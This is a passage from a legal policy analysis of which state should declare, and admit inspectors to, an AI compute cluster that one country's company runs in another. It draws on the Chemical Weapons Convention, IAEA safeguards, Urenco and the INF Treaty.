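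The judgment comes from one national court in urgent proceedings, so it does not bind other states. Its reasoning would still help a subsidiary in B resist an order from A to shut down its cluster or hand over its records. It would not help the parent, so A can avoid the ground on which the American government lost by ordering the parent to report.

### Blocking statutes and duties to report

The European Union made this kind of resistance law in 1996, after the United States adopted sanctions aimed at foreign companies doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, lists particular American laws in an annex. Companies incorporated in the EU must not comply with a listed law unless the European Commission authorises them to, which it can do when not complying would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. Courts in the EU cannot enforce foreign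 judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses that the laws cause them. The EU added renewed American sanctions on Iran to the annex in 2018.

The statute protects a host state's own companies, so it covers an American company's French subsidiary but not its French branch. It applies only to laws listed in its annex, so an American duty to report clusters would not conflict with it unless the EU added that duty to the list. If the EU did, even filing a report could be unlawful, because the statute bans compliance with "any requirement or prohibition" based on a listed law. The statute also requires companies to inform the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests.

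One blocking law, passed by France in 1968 and strengthened in 1980, restricts disclosing sensitive economic and technical information to foreign authorities, and disclosing documents for use as evidence in foreign proceedings. In a 1987 case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that the law did not deprive American courts of the power to order a party to produce evidence. A company could therefore face a penalty in France for disclosing information and in the United States for refusing.

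A duty only to report should provoke less conflict than the pipeline ban did. The ban obliged European subsidiaries to break contracts and did tangible harm to European workers and gas buyers, whereas a company can report the number of chips in a building and keep operating. Gulf governments have also tolerated American reporting conditions on chip licences for G42 and Humain, though they had a strong reason to, because the companies wanted the chips. A reporting duty without such a benefit might be less welcome.

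Secrecy would cause more friction. The UAE might not mind the US government knowing how many chips are near Al Dhafra Air Base, but object if the United States declared the number to a treaty body that passed it to China. It could then prohibit operators in the country from releasing details of critical infrastructure. American lawyers could still obtain the parent company's purchase records in the United States, but the subsidiary's staff in Abu Dhabi would break Emirati law if they sent the current inventory.

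Consent by treaty would remove most of this conflict. If A and B both joined a treaty, B could agree that A may collect reports from its companies about clusters in B, and that B's secrecy laws will not prevent those companies from answering. The French law already makes an exception for treaties and international agreements. The 1956 treaty in *Sensor* had the opposite effect, because it made Sensor Dutch, but it also shows that two states can agree which of them a company belongs to for a given purpose. A and B could agree that a wholly owned subsidiary has its parent's nationality for declarations and keeps its own for everything else.

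B would also have to consent to inspections, because a reporting clause would not cover them. If B consented in the treaty, it would not have to decide again each time inspectors asked to enter. If the cluster were in a data embassy like Estonia's, B's consent would not be enough, because B would already have promised the guest state to keep its own officials out. The guest state would also have to accept inspections, either by joining the treaty or by amending the hosting agreement.

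## Does the Chemical Weapons Convention reach nationals' conduct abroad?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 parties to make chemical weapons work a crime for their nationals wherever they do it. It also requires them to declare civilian chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, but that duty depends on where the plant is located. The Convention therefore only partly supports a proposal to make state A answer for a cluster that its company runs in state B.

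### What Article VII obliges a party to do

Article VII deals with national laws, and its first paragraph, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, has subparagraphs (a), (b) and (c). To see how they work, suppose a subsidiary of a company from A runs a chemical plant in B instead of a cluster, and some of the staff secretly make sarin, a nerve agent.

Subparagraph (a) requires each party to prohibit individuals and companies ("natural and legal persons") from chemical weapons activity on its territory, and to enact criminal laws against it. The duty also covers other places under the party's jurisdiction "as recognized by international law", such as ships that fly its flag. B must therefore be able to prosecute the staff, whatever their nationality, and must prohibit the subsidiary from doing the work.

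Subparagraph (b) forbids a party to permit such activity in any place under its control. "Control" here means control by a government, as in the International Law Commission's later articles, so the subparagraph does not make A responsible for its company's plant.

Subparagraph (c) requires each party to extend the criminal law it passed under (a) to prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". State A must therefore be able to prosecute any of its citizens who made sarin at the plant, even though State B can prosecute them too. The Convention does not give either state's claim priority.

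The wording limits this duty to natural persons, so it leaves out companies and depends on the nationality of individual staff, whoever employs them. Suppose A is the United States, B is the UAE, and an Indian chemist made the sarin. India would need a law that covered him under (c), and the UAE would need one under (a). The United States would have no duty to prosecute him, even though an American company owned the plant.

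The clause also applies only to activity that the Convention prohibits to its parties. Article I prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons, preparing to use them, and helping anyone else do these things. If a citizen of A managed a lawful solvent plant in B and hid it from B's government, he would probably break B's reporting law but would not have done anything Article I prohibits.

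The closing phrase, "in conformity with international law", keeps A within the limits of the *Lotus* judgment, so A's police may not arrest the chemist in B and have to wait until he comes home or B hands him over. Article VII obliges parties to give one another legal assistance, so B should help A collect evidence at the plant if B has joined the Convention.

### Why the clause leaves out companies

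The omission looks deliberate, since subparagraph (a) names companies and (c) does not. Article VII gives no reason for it, but differences between legal systems probably explain part of it. In the early 1990s many states did not apply criminal law to companies. France began to do so only in 1994, and Germany still imposes administrative fines on companies instead of convicting them. Such states could hardly have promised to extend criminal liability to their companies abroad when they did not impose it at home.

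Governments had also quarrelled recently over who could regulate companies abroad. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, European governments rejected American authority over subsidiaries on their soil, ten years before the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted the Convention's text in September 1992. Limiting the clause to individuals avoided that argument, because few governments object when another state punishes its own citizens for making nerve gas. The timing suggests that the negotiators limited it for this reason, but they may have had others.

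Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the next comparable treaty covers only natural persons in its clause on conduct abroad. That treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, obliges parties to prohibit nuclear explosions by such nationals anywhere. It is not in force.

The gap is smaller in practice than the text suggests. If directors at the parent's headquarters in A ordered the sarin, paid for it or shipped the equipment, they and the parent company acted on A's territory, and subparagraph (a) already obliges A to prohibit that. The ban on helping others also covers much of what a parent might do for a subsidiary. A's duty does not cover a company mainly when its branch in B acts without any help from headquarters.

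### Who declares a foreign-owned chemical plant

The duties in Article VI, which governs the civilian chemical industry, do not depend on nationality. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) quotes the article's central duty: each party must ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes "within its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". Parties must also open the relevant facilities in those places to verification.

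A treaty can extend a duty to what a state's companies do abroad if it applies the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to activities. Article VI of the Convention applies the phrase to places. State A has jurisdiction over the parent company, but that does not make a plant in state B a place under A's jurisdiction. The argument for making A declare a cluster in B would therefore be weaker under a treaty that copied Article VI than under one that referred to "activities under a party's jurisdiction".

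For the plant in the example, the subsidiary reports to B's National Authority, the office each party must set up to deal with the OPCW. B files a yearly declaration and must admit OPCW inspectors to verify it. Whether the declaration must include a plant depends on which chemicals the plant handles and how much of them. The threshold is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and can also be made into mustard gas. A files nothing about the plant, though both states report their trade in the listed chemicals.

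The Convention's Verification Annex also requires B to give the plant site's address and the name of the owner or company that operates it. The MIRI draft's register of clusters would not record the operator, so its Technical Body would learn less about foreign-run clusters than the OPCW learns about foreign-run plants from the host's filing. However, the name B gives may be that of a local subsidiary, and someone would still have to trace the parent company.

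The Annex defines a plant site as a group of plants in one locality under one operational control, together with their shared infrastructure. A cluster treaty could use a similar definition to decide whether several halls count as one entry. This would work well where a single company runs everything, but on a shared campus like Abu Dhabi's, the treaty would have to specify whose control matters.

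American law follows the same territorial rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to persons and facilities in the United States, including its territories and other places under its jurisdiction or control. An American company does not report its plant in Germany to BIS, because Germany declares it, but a German company must report its plant in Texas, even if it runs the plant through a branch. For branches, BIS's 2024 proposal on AI clusters would have reversed both results, requiring reports on clusters run by an American company's branch in Germany but not on those run by a German company's branch in Texas.

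The OPCW's standards for national laws keep the distinction between punishing nationals and declaring plants. The OPCW lists seven "initial measures" as the minimum for a party that has no chemical weapons and no declarable plant on its territory, and one of them is criminal law that covers nationals abroad. Laws for declaring plants and admitting inspectors are "additional measures" for parties that have such facilities. Under these standards, a state whose companies owned a hundred plants abroad and none at home would need a law to punish its citizens, but not one to collect reports on the plants.

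The table applies these provisions to the plant in B.

| Provision | Duty | Reach | State with the duty in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article VI | Declare plants and admit inspectors | Places on the party's territory or under its jurisdiction or control | B |
| Article VII(1)(a) | Prohibit weapons activity by individuals and companies | The party's territory and other places under its jurisdiction | B for the subsidiary and its staff; A for what the parent does in A |
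| Article VII(1)(b) | Permit no weapons activity | Places under the party's control | B; A only if it controlled the area as a government |
| Article VII(1)(c) | Punish weapons activity by individual nationals | Anywhere | A for its own citizens; any other party for its own |

### National laws that go further

A party may do more than subparagraph (c) requires, and Britain does so for companies. Section 2 of its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon. Section 3 applies that ban abroad to British nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. A British company would therefore commit a crime under British law if its branch in B made sarin, but a subsidiary incorporated in B would not, as the *Barcelona Traction* test would suggest.

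Section 3 extends only the weapons offences in section 2 to conduct abroad. The Act's powers to demand information for Britain's declarations are in a separate part, which section 3 does not mention. The Act therefore reaches companies abroad only to punish them for those offences, and the list of plants that Britain sends to the OPCW still covers only plants in Britain.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 covers offences abroad by American nationals, against American victims, or against property that the US government owns, leases or uses. It takes its definition of a national from immigration law, which deals with individuals, so an American company whose foreign branch made sarin would probably fall outside the Act unless it harmed American victims or such property. The Act would still cover the company's American staff. Export rules partly fill this gap by forbidding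 American companies and their foreign branches to support chemical weapons production in any country without a licence.

A few parties require no nationality link. Swedish courts may try a crime against the Convention wherever it happened and whoever committed it, according to an OPCW letter to the UN (OPCW, 2014). Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland have taken the same approach, known as universal jurisdiction. Most parties do only what the Convention explicitly requires.

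The Convention forbids a party to produce, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin and others with few peaceful uses, anywhere outside the parties' territories. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) counted 102 parties that had fully applied this ban to individuals and companies, with criminal penalties, and three that had done so in part. The ban is the closest the Convention comes to limiting where a company may put a facility abroad, but it does not require the company's home state to declare anything.

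### How many parties have extended their criminal law

As of 31 July 2025, 132 of the 193 parties had criminal law that fully covered their nationals' conduct abroad, and nine had law that partly covered it, according to the OPCW. The other 52 parties, or 27%, had no reported law of this kind 28 years after the Convention took effect. The table also gives earlier counts from the OPCW's letter to the UN, its 2012 report, and its *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports from 2019 and 2024.

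| Date | Parties with the law | Share of parties | Parties with the law in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 114 | 61% | No figure |
| July 2012 | 116 | 62% | No figure |
| April 2014 | 121 | 64% | No figure |
| July 2019 | 126 | 65% | No figure |
| July 2024 | 131 | 68% | 7 |
| July 2025 | 132 | 68% | 9 |

The number rose by 18 in 14 years. At that rate, national laws on conduct abroad would spread too slowly for a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would give parties 120 days to find and register their clusters.

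Many states criminalize chemical weapons at home but do not extend that law to their citizens abroad. In 2024, the OPCW counted 149 parties with full penalties for chemical weapons offences and 131 that had fully extended their law abroad. Bahrain, one of the Gulf host states, had penalties at home but no extension abroad in 2012, 2019 and 2024. China had no extension in the 2019 list and a full one in the 2024 list.

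The figures are less reliable than they look because the parties supply the information themselves. In 2025, 136 parties answered the OPCW's request for an update, and it generally left the entries of the other 57 unchanged. Several parties told the OPCW that they lacked a comprehensive overview of their own laws on the Convention. The series also has small inconsistencies. The OPCW's letter reported 121 parties in April 2014, but a chart in the 2025 report gives 122 for 2013.

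The OPCW checks only whether a state's law covers individual nationals, so Britain's law, which also covers companies, is counted the same as one that covers only individuals. The count of 132 states therefore does not show how many parties could prosecute a company for what it did abroad, and a drafter cannot cite it as evidence that all 132 accept such prosecutions.

### Prosecutions

There appears to be no reported case of a state using its Convention legislation to try one of its own nationals for chemical weapons work abroad. The closest thing to a survey is the OPCW's letter to the UN, in which the OPCW found no state that had used such legislation to prosecute anyone under universal jurisdiction. This is weaker evidence about trials of nationals, because the OPCW did not search for them separately, but every prosecution the letter describes relied on other law.

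The closest case to the example is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Saddam Hussein's government used it to make mustard gas, which it then used against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. On 23 December 2005 the District Court of The Hague convicted van Anraat of aiding and abetting violations of the laws and customs of war and sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it found the necessary intent unproven. An appeals court raised the sentence to seventeen years in 2007, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but reduced the sentence by six months.

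The Netherlands tried van Anraat as a Dutch national, so the case shows a state punishing a citizen for helping a foreign chemical weapons programme. But the court convicted him under the law of war crimes. It could not have used legislation under the Convention, because none existed when he made the sales. The prosecution also depended on Iraq using the gas, since there would have been no war crime for him to assist if Iraq had only stored it. Subparagraph (c) would cover that situation, because it applies to producing and stockpiling as well as use.

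Denmark's charges against Nizar al-Khazraji, an Iraqi general living there, also concerned war crimes, along with human rights abuses. He escaped from house arrest in 2003, and his trial was never completed.

Prosecutors have used Convention legislation for acts committed in their own countries. In 2018 British prosecutors charged two Russians under the 1996 Act with possessing and using a nerve agent in Salisbury. In the best-known American case, a Pennsylvania woman put irritant chemicals on another woman's car, mailbox and door, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that the 1998 Act did not cover her conduct. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian firms of shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences, an offence they committed in Belgium.

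Subparagraph (c) may still be useful despite the lack of trials, since few people make chemical weapons abroad and it may deter some others. But those who do make them often work for a foreign government, which will not hand them over or let investigators into the plant. The same difficulty would arise with a secret cluster that the host government wanted to keep.

### What a cluster treaty could borrow

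A treaty could copy subparagraph (c) and prohibit operating a cluster that no party has declared. A would then have to punish its citizens who ran such a cluster in B. But B, not the operator, is responsible for the declaration, so if a ministry in B missed the filing deadline, an engineer from A could become a criminal without having done anything wrong. It would be fairer to punish people who run a large cluster without reporting it to the host state's authority, or who help hide it from inspectors.

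The clause would also have to name companies, as the British Act does. Otherwise A would be required to prosecute an engineer but not the employer who told him to conceal the machines. The British wording would cover a company's branch in B but not its subsidiary there. A could still reach a parent company that organised the concealment from its headquarters, since it would have acted in A.

A duty based on staff nationality would fall on many states. If a data hall in Abu Dhabi employed engineers from ten countries, each country would need a law that covered its own citizens. Having such a law would be a smaller responsibility for the company's home state than declaring the cluster, and it might be the only responsibility an engineer's home state has.

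Criminal law would not give the treaty body a list of clusters. Subparagraph (c) does not oblige A to find out where its citizens work or to tell the OPCW what they are building. A prosecutor in A needs a reason to open a case, and for an undeclared cluster the reason would probably be a whistleblower's report, a satellite image or a discrepancy in chip sales records. A could make its companies report their clusters abroad, as the United States proposed to do with its own companies in 2024, but Article VII offers no model for such a law.

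Article III of the Convention requires each party to declare the chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, as well as any in places under its jurisdiction or control. The owner in that clause is the state itself, so the clause would be a precedent for making A declare a cluster that A's own armed forces owned in B, but not one that belonged to a private company from A.

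## How have arms treaties handled one state's facility on another state's soil?

Governments have long kept weapons, bases and laboratories in other countries, and some arms treaties have had to settle which state is responsible for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, nuclear safeguards and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles each did this differently. All three dealt mainly with things that a government owned or directed, so they are only partial precedents for a private company's cluster.

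### The "Host State" in chemical weapons inspections

If state A's army owned a store of chemical weapons in state B, Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention would require A to declare it, but inspectors could reach it only by crossing B's territory. Part I of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore gives the two states separate titles. B is the "Host State", meaning the state where another party's facilities are located. A is the "inspected State Party", which usually means the state where an inspection takes place but here means the owner.

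When one state's facility is on another state's territory, Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex gives the first state the rights and duties of an inspected state. The host state must facilitate the inspection and give the team the support it needs to work on time.

| Stage | A, the inspected state | B, the Host State |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing inspectors | May reject names in advance | May also reject names in advance |
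| Notice | Learns of the inspection and must acknowledge it within an hour | Learns of the inspection at the same moment |
| Entry | Helps as necessary | Admits the team and helps it reach the site within 12 hours |
| At the site | Gives access, supplies information and may accompany the team | Supports the inspection and may add its own escorts |
| Afterwards | Receives the report and may comment on it | Has no stated right to the report |

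This addresses the difficulty with a cluster abroad by separating responsibility for the facility from the duty to let inspectors into the country. A could take responsibility for a declaration's contents without claiming any power over B's border, and B could admit inspectors without vouching for chips it had never counted.

B would still have some influence over who came, because inspectors visiting A's facility in B must be acceptable to both states. A party has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and need not give a reason, but neither state can remove an inspector from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. Under the same rule in a cluster treaty, the UAE could keep a particular inspector out of Abu Dhabi even if the United States had accepted that person.

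The rule on reports would be harder for a Gulf host to accept. Inspectors write a confidential report within ten days and give it to the inspected state. If the United States were the inspected state for Stargate UAE, it would receive the findings about a data hall that an Emirati company built and probably equipped, and the UAE would have to ask for a copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for facilities abroad apply to facilities "of" a party, and its Verification Annex doesn't define that word. If it referred to the owner's nationality, the United States would be the inspected state for an American company's chemical plant in Germany. But under Article VI, Germany declares that plant and receives the inspectors, so "of" more likely refers to facilities that the state itself owns or runs. A cluster treaty that copied the wording would make the host solely responsible for a private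 company's cluster. To make the company's home state the inspected state, the drafters would have to mention facilities that the state's companies own or operate.

### When the host has not joined the Convention

A party whose facility stands in a non-party state keeps its duties as the inspected state and must also take "all necessary measures" to ensure that inspections can take place there and that the host accepts the inspectors. If it can't secure access for them, it must demonstrate that it took those measures.

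This is a duty of effort, so A doesn't break the rule just because B refuses entry. But A has to prove that it tried, and the annex doesn't list the measures that count. For an army's weapons store, they might include diplomatic pressure, a new lease or moving the weapons home. With a private cluster, A could order the parent company to write access for inspectors into its contracts in B, or refuse export licences for more chips until B agreed to admit inspectors. If A let its companies build in B without raising the subject of inspections, it would find it hard to show that it had done everything necessary.

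The annex also covers the reverse case, a place on a party's territory that is under the jurisdiction or control of a non-party, such as a foreign base. The party must then meet the obligations of both an inspected state and a Host State. If it fails to get inspectors in, it too must demonstrate its efforts to do so.

The reverse rule would be useful for data embassies. If Saudi Arabia enacted its draft hub law and gave a non-party state jurisdiction over an AI hub, a rule modelled on it would leave Saudi Arabia responsible for securing access for inspectors. Saudi Arabia would therefore have a reason to settle access before signing the hosting agreement.

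### Nuclear activities under a state's control "anywhere"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The UK government (2018), in its agreement with the IAEA, restates the promise that states without nuclear weapons make under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within their territories, under their jurisdiction or carried out under their control anywhere". The IAEA's agreement with several European states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, uses the same formula, as printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1973).

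The formula covers more than Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it refers to a state's control over activities rather than places, and the word "anywhere" removes the territorial limit. If A's government ran a reactor in B, that activity would be under A's control and within B's territory, so both states' promises would cover it.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state that exports nuclear material is responsible for it until the importing state takes over, which happens at the latest when the material arrives. The same rule for chips would make A account for a shipment until it reached the data hall and B account for it afterwards, whichever company owned the chips. This would help the treaty body track the chips to B, but it would not make A declare the cluster once they were there.

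The IAEA later asked for information about work that involves no nuclear material. A state can bring uranium-enrichment centrifuges to an advanced stage of development without putting any uranium in them, so inspectors who only counted material would miss the project. Under the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, states therefore provide a general description and the location of certain research. The provision covers research "carried out anywhere" that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf.

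The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains how to apply the clause, but it is advisory and only the protocol is binding. Under the guidelines, the clause covers any relevant research in which the state is involved, such as through "ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing". The state has to explain its connection to each project and list each of the project's sites separately, including those in other countries.

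In one of the IAEA's examples, a government agency of Ruritania, an invented country, joins a study of nuclear waste with the atomic energy commission of Uratopia, another invented country, at a research centre in Uratopia. Ruritania's declaration gives the centre's name and its address in Uratopia. Uratopia would presumably declare the same study, since its commission takes part. This duplication does little harm, but if two states declared the same compute cluster, its chips would be counted twice.

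When research is private, the state where it takes place must make "every reasonable effort" to describe it, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes. Privately funded work on reactor design is not covered unless the state is involved in some other way. If a company from A paid for centrifuge research in B without government involvement, only B would have to try to report it. A hyperscaler's cluster is more like this private research than like the government study in Uratopia.

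The clause also varies between states. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, has a protocol, published by the UK government, that covers only research done for, in cooperation with, or otherwise relevant to a state without them. Lexaris' *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* reproduces the protocol for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, under which each state declares the research it is involved in and Euratom declares such things as uranium mines. A cluster treaty could likewise divide a declaration according to who holds the information. B could declare the building and its electricity use, and A could declare the parent company's purchase records.

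### Urenco's plants

Urenco enriches uranium for reactor fuel, but the same machines could make material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created the framework for Urenco in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the company, and German power companies hold the rest.

The arrangement involved foreign soil from the beginning. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, ministers agreed in March 1969 that each country would build a pilot plant, and the partners put the German one in the Netherlands for political reasons. The Dutch and West German governments later accepted safeguards under the same Euratom agreement, which had the stated aim, among others, of avoiding unnecessary duplication. Euratom reports on nuclear material for both countries, so the IAEA could receive a single set of accounts whether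 a plant counted as Dutch or German. The United States and the UAE have no comparable shared body to report on Stargate UAE.

The three governments also kept some collective control over the company. Under the Almelo text published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a Joint Committee decides questions about safeguards. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so any government can block the others. When the Dutch government agreed in 2013 to sell its shares, the sale had to fit within this framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The governments' control over the sensitive parts of the business therefore rested on the treaty as well as on shares, and could have survived a sale to private investors.

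Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, is the closest of these cases to a cluster abroad, because a foreign company owns a sensitive commercial facility on the host's soil. The three governments made an agreement with the United States on 24 July 1992 about building and running an enrichment plant in the United States. A later agreement, held by the Dutch nuclear archive Laka, confirms that the 1992 terms still apply to Eunice. The United States licenses the plant as host, and the owners' governments protect their interests through the agreement.

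The United States and the UAE could write a similar agreement for Stargate UAE, with a committee to decide what either government tells the treaty body. They would start from a much weaker position than the Almelo governments, which had sponsored the centrifuge work and created the company's legal framework before the business grew. Companies arranged Stargate UAE by contract, and the U.S. and UAE governments have so far set up only a general working group on AI.

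### American missiles in Western Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty put the duty to declare on the home state alone. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987). The treaty required both states to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, and some Soviet missiles were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

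The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) calls countries that hosted American or Soviet missiles covered by the treaty "basing countries". Its memorandum listed the missiles, launchers and support structures that the United States and the Soviet Union each possessed on 1 November 1987, wherever they were. Each party had to update its data within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and every six months after that. The basing countries were not parties to the treaty and made no declarations under it.

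Soviet inspectors nevertheless had to enter those countries. The treaty let each side inspect the other's sites in basing countries as well as on the other's own territory. It allowed 20 of the main type of inspection a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. No more than half of a year's inspections could take place in any one basing country. Each side gave an assurance in the treaty that its basing countries had agreed to the inspections, because the two governments could not consent for them.

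The American allies gave theirs in a separate agreement. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain signed it in Brussels three days after the treaty. The text is in the US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*. The allies agreed to help the United States carry out its treaty duties on their territory and took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its facilities there.

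The Soviet Union told the United States that inspectors were coming, and the United States immediately told the host country. At least an hour before the inspectors left the airport, the United States told the host which site they would visit. The host had to help them reach the site within nine hours of the Soviet Union naming it. The host could choose the route, examine the inspectors' equipment alongside the Americans and nominate one of its officials as an escort.

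Hosts could object to an inspector only because of a criminal offence or a past expulsion, which were fewer grounds than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In return, they could ask the United States for a briefing after each inspection, and the United States needed their agreement before accepting changes to the inspection rules that directly affected them. The United States also paid for the food, lodging and transport services it requested.

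This model would suit a first agreement between the United States and China. The United States could declare the clusters its companies run in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE could agree to admit Chinese inspectors without joining the agreement. The UAE's right to choose the inspectors' route would matter at Stargate UAE because there is an air base nearby. The UAE would also have consented before inspectors arrived, which it would not have done under the AI Frontiers proposal to place inspectors inside AI companies.

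But the United States owned the missiles, knew their serial numbers and could order its soldiers to open the gates. It has no such authority over a private company's machines in Abu Dhabi. To declare them, it would need a domestic law requiring companies to report them, and G42 could still refuse to let anyone count chips it owned.

The INF Treaty's reliance on possession left a gap. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. The treaty banned missiles of this type, but West Germany possessed them and was not a party, so they were not on the American list. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised in August 1987 to dismantle them, which resolved the dispute without making West Germany a party. If G42 owned the chips at Stargate UAE and an American treaty covered only chips that American companies owned, the cluster would likewise be left off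 the American list, even though Americans ran it.

When the Soviet Union broke up, sites that had all belonged to one party were then spread across several new countries. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists six successor states with sites open to inspection. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, had a smaller role. The United States treated the new states as successors to the treaty, so it did not have to negotiate access to each site as though the site were in a basing country.

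### Would public money or a licence amount to state control?

A home state might have to declare a private cluster under one of these models if its links to the cluster made it partly the state's own. Whether they would depends on the kind of control the treaty means. No grant or export licence would give A control over a place in B in the Chemical Weapons Convention's sense, because A would still not govern there. The nuclear formula covers control over an activity, which is easier to establish. The Additional Protocol's research clause has an even lower threshold, because either funding or specific authorisation alone is enough.

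The US government's most common link to a Gulf cluster is an export licence. Judging by their published terms, the licences for G42 and Humain did not approve any particular training run, so on a strict reading the US government has not "specifically authorized" what the chips are used for. An American lawyer could still point out that the IAEA's examples of state involvement include licensing, and that a government that sets continuing conditions on a data centre does more than approve a sale.

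Under the looser reading, the United States would declare G42's cluster because the chips needed a licence, but it might not declare an American company's cluster in Germany, where the chips did not need one. B would also meet the test, since it grants the land rights and the grid connection. To avoid these results, a treaty based on licensing would have to specify that only a licence to operate the cluster counts, or perhaps one to train a model on it. If A had to approve large training runs, as the MIRI draft would require for some of them, A would have specifically authorised each run it approved, including runs in B. That would be a good reason for A to report the run, but a weaker reason for it to declare the building.

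Whether public funding obliges a government to declare a cluster is a question of degree. If the US Defense Department paid OpenAI to train a model at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would be doing that work on the government's behalf. Under a clause like the protocol's, the United States would describe the project and give its address in Abu Dhabi. If the department bought ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, it would be a customer like any other, even if some of its queries ran on the cluster. If such purchases counted, every government with a subscription would have to declare the cluster, including the UAE, whose agencies Oracle's chairman expects the cluster to serve. Drafters could avoid this by counting only projects that a government commissions, or clusters that reserve most of their capacity for it.

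State ownership is the clearest link between a state and a cluster abroad. Because the Saudi state owns Humain, a cluster that Humain ran in Texas would fit the IAEA's example of involvement through ownership. G42's ties to the Emirati government make it a harder case, and no government owns OpenAI or Oracle. A treaty that made states declare only the foreign clusters they own would therefore require declarations from Saudi Arabia, and perhaps the UAE, but leave out most American clusters abroad, which Gulf negotiators would be unlikely to accept.

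OpenAI's coordination with the US government is not enough to meet any of these tests. American officials don't decide which jobs the cluster runs, and if Oracle's contract ended, the US government would have no right to take over the hall.

The case for American responsibility would be much stronger for a cluster that the armed forces ran inside their own base. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian use of nuclear material, says in a policy note (NRC) that American bases abroad count as part of the United States for carrying out American laws. They are also the host's territory, so treaties and other documents divide the rights between the two countries. The commission leaves nuclear material on these bases to the armed forces' own permit system. A military cluster inside Al Dhafra Air Base could follow the INF pattern, with the United States declaring it and the UAE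 consenting to inspections.

Stargate UAE is outside the fence, and its operators are private companies. Under the Additional Protocol's pattern, the host would describe a cluster that had no government money, approval or work behind it, but would only have to make "every reasonable effort" to do so. The IAEA explains that it does not ask states for information beyond their reach. That allowance is sensible for a small laboratory that a ministry may not know about, but too generous for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which the host can find from its own electricity records.

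## Should one state declare the cluster, or both?

If states A and B have both joined the treaty, the treaty could require one or both of them to declare the cluster in B.

Double declaration can distort the total. Suppose a treaty capped the parties' clusters at a combined 20 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of the real capacity stood in clusters that two states declared. If the treaty body simply added up the filings, the parties would appear to reach the cap when they had built only about 18.2 million:

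20,000,000 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 18,200,000

Two governments will also sometimes give different figures for the same cluster, and officials then have to find out why. Each extra filing makes the cluster's location and size harder to keep secret, because it puts them in another ministry's files. Iran's threat against Stargate UAE shows why a host might want few copies of that information.

If both states declare a cluster, the treaty body can check each declaration against the other. When only one state declares a facility, the treaty body finds mistakes mainly by inspection, and inspectors can visit few sites. The OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 civilian chemical facilities open to inspection at the end of 2024 and carried out 200 inspections that year, enough for about 4% of them. In 108 of those inspections, it recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations also led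 to three visits to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection. Only the host state declares such plants, so the OPCW had no second declaration that might have exposed the errors earlier.

### Abandoned chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires two declarations for abandoned weapons, which it defines as those that one state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the second state's consent. *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, a part of the Convention's Verification Annex, requires both states to report the weapons' location, type, quantity and condition. Each state has 30 days from the date the Convention takes effect for it. A state that discovers abandoned weapons later has 180 days from the discovery.

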